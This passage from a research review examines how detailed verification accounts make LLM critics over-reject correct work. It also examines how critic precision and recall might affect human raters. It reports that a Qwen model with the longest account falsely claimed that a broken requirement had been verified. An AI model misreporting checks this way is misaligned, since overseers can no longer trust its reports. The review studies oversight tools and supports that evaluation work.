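A detailed account made these models stricter reviewers, though one might expect it to make them less vigilant. They still caught the errors but rejected more correct work, which lowered their accuracy by ten points. A developer who saw only the accuracy might have concluded that the models had become worse at finding errors and looked for a more capable one, when the problem was their threshold for rejecting work.

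The claim that sensitivity stayed the same is less certain than the table suggests. Without an account, the models missed only about four of some 285 flawed recommendations, and with a detailed one they missed none. At a hit rate of 100%, z is infinite, so Chen and colleagues applied a standard correction, which strongly affects d′. Testing whether a detailed account can also hide mistakes would require errors that are harder to detect.

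The effect varied greatly between models. An open model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no account of the checking, and 96% when they came with the longest account. When a recommendation did break a requirement, the longest account also falsely claimed that the requirement had been verified. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. The Qwen model's confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced wrong rejections considerably, but in the three open models they still rose as the account became more detailed.

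A critic's false-alarm rate may therefore depend on how much explanation comes with an answer, so developers should test the critic on answers in the form it will review. No people took part in this experiment, so it can't show whether the amount of explanation also makes raters stricter or more lenient.

### The missing comparison between critics

None of these trials compared one critic with another. The most direct test would give the same raters critiques from several critics with known precision and recall, then check the raters' judgements against an answer key. Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no such trial, though one may exist elsewhere, for instance in the medical literature.

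*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) is among the studies that come close to testing whether critic scores predict rater accuracy. The researchers made up the output of an AI that marks people in video, so they could control exactly how many people it missed and how many false alarms it raised. But participants only said whether the AI had done a good job and did not use it to make their own judgements, so the study measures how people see an AI's errors, not how those errors affect their accuracy.

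*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in payments from SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It varies the share of detectable errors that the AI flags from 60% to 100%, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, whatever the detection rate. A higher detection rate therefore always leads to more corrections. But the simulation also assumes that 80% of flags are correct, so an AI that flags more errors also raises more false alarms. If reviewers became less careful as the number of flags grew, or came to trust an AI that rarely missed anything, the share of flagged errors they correct would change, and a trial would have to measure by how much.

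Researchers could run such a trial with a single real critic. They could take its complaints about answers with known errors, remove some of the correct ones to lower its recall, and add false ones to lower its precision. Because the style would stay the same, differences in the raters' accuracy would be easier to attribute to the complaints. The trial would also need to include answers without errors, and its results would need to separate errors the critic pointed out from errors it missed. Raters would need to work with each version for some time, because they can adjust their trust in a critic only after seeing a few of its mistakes.
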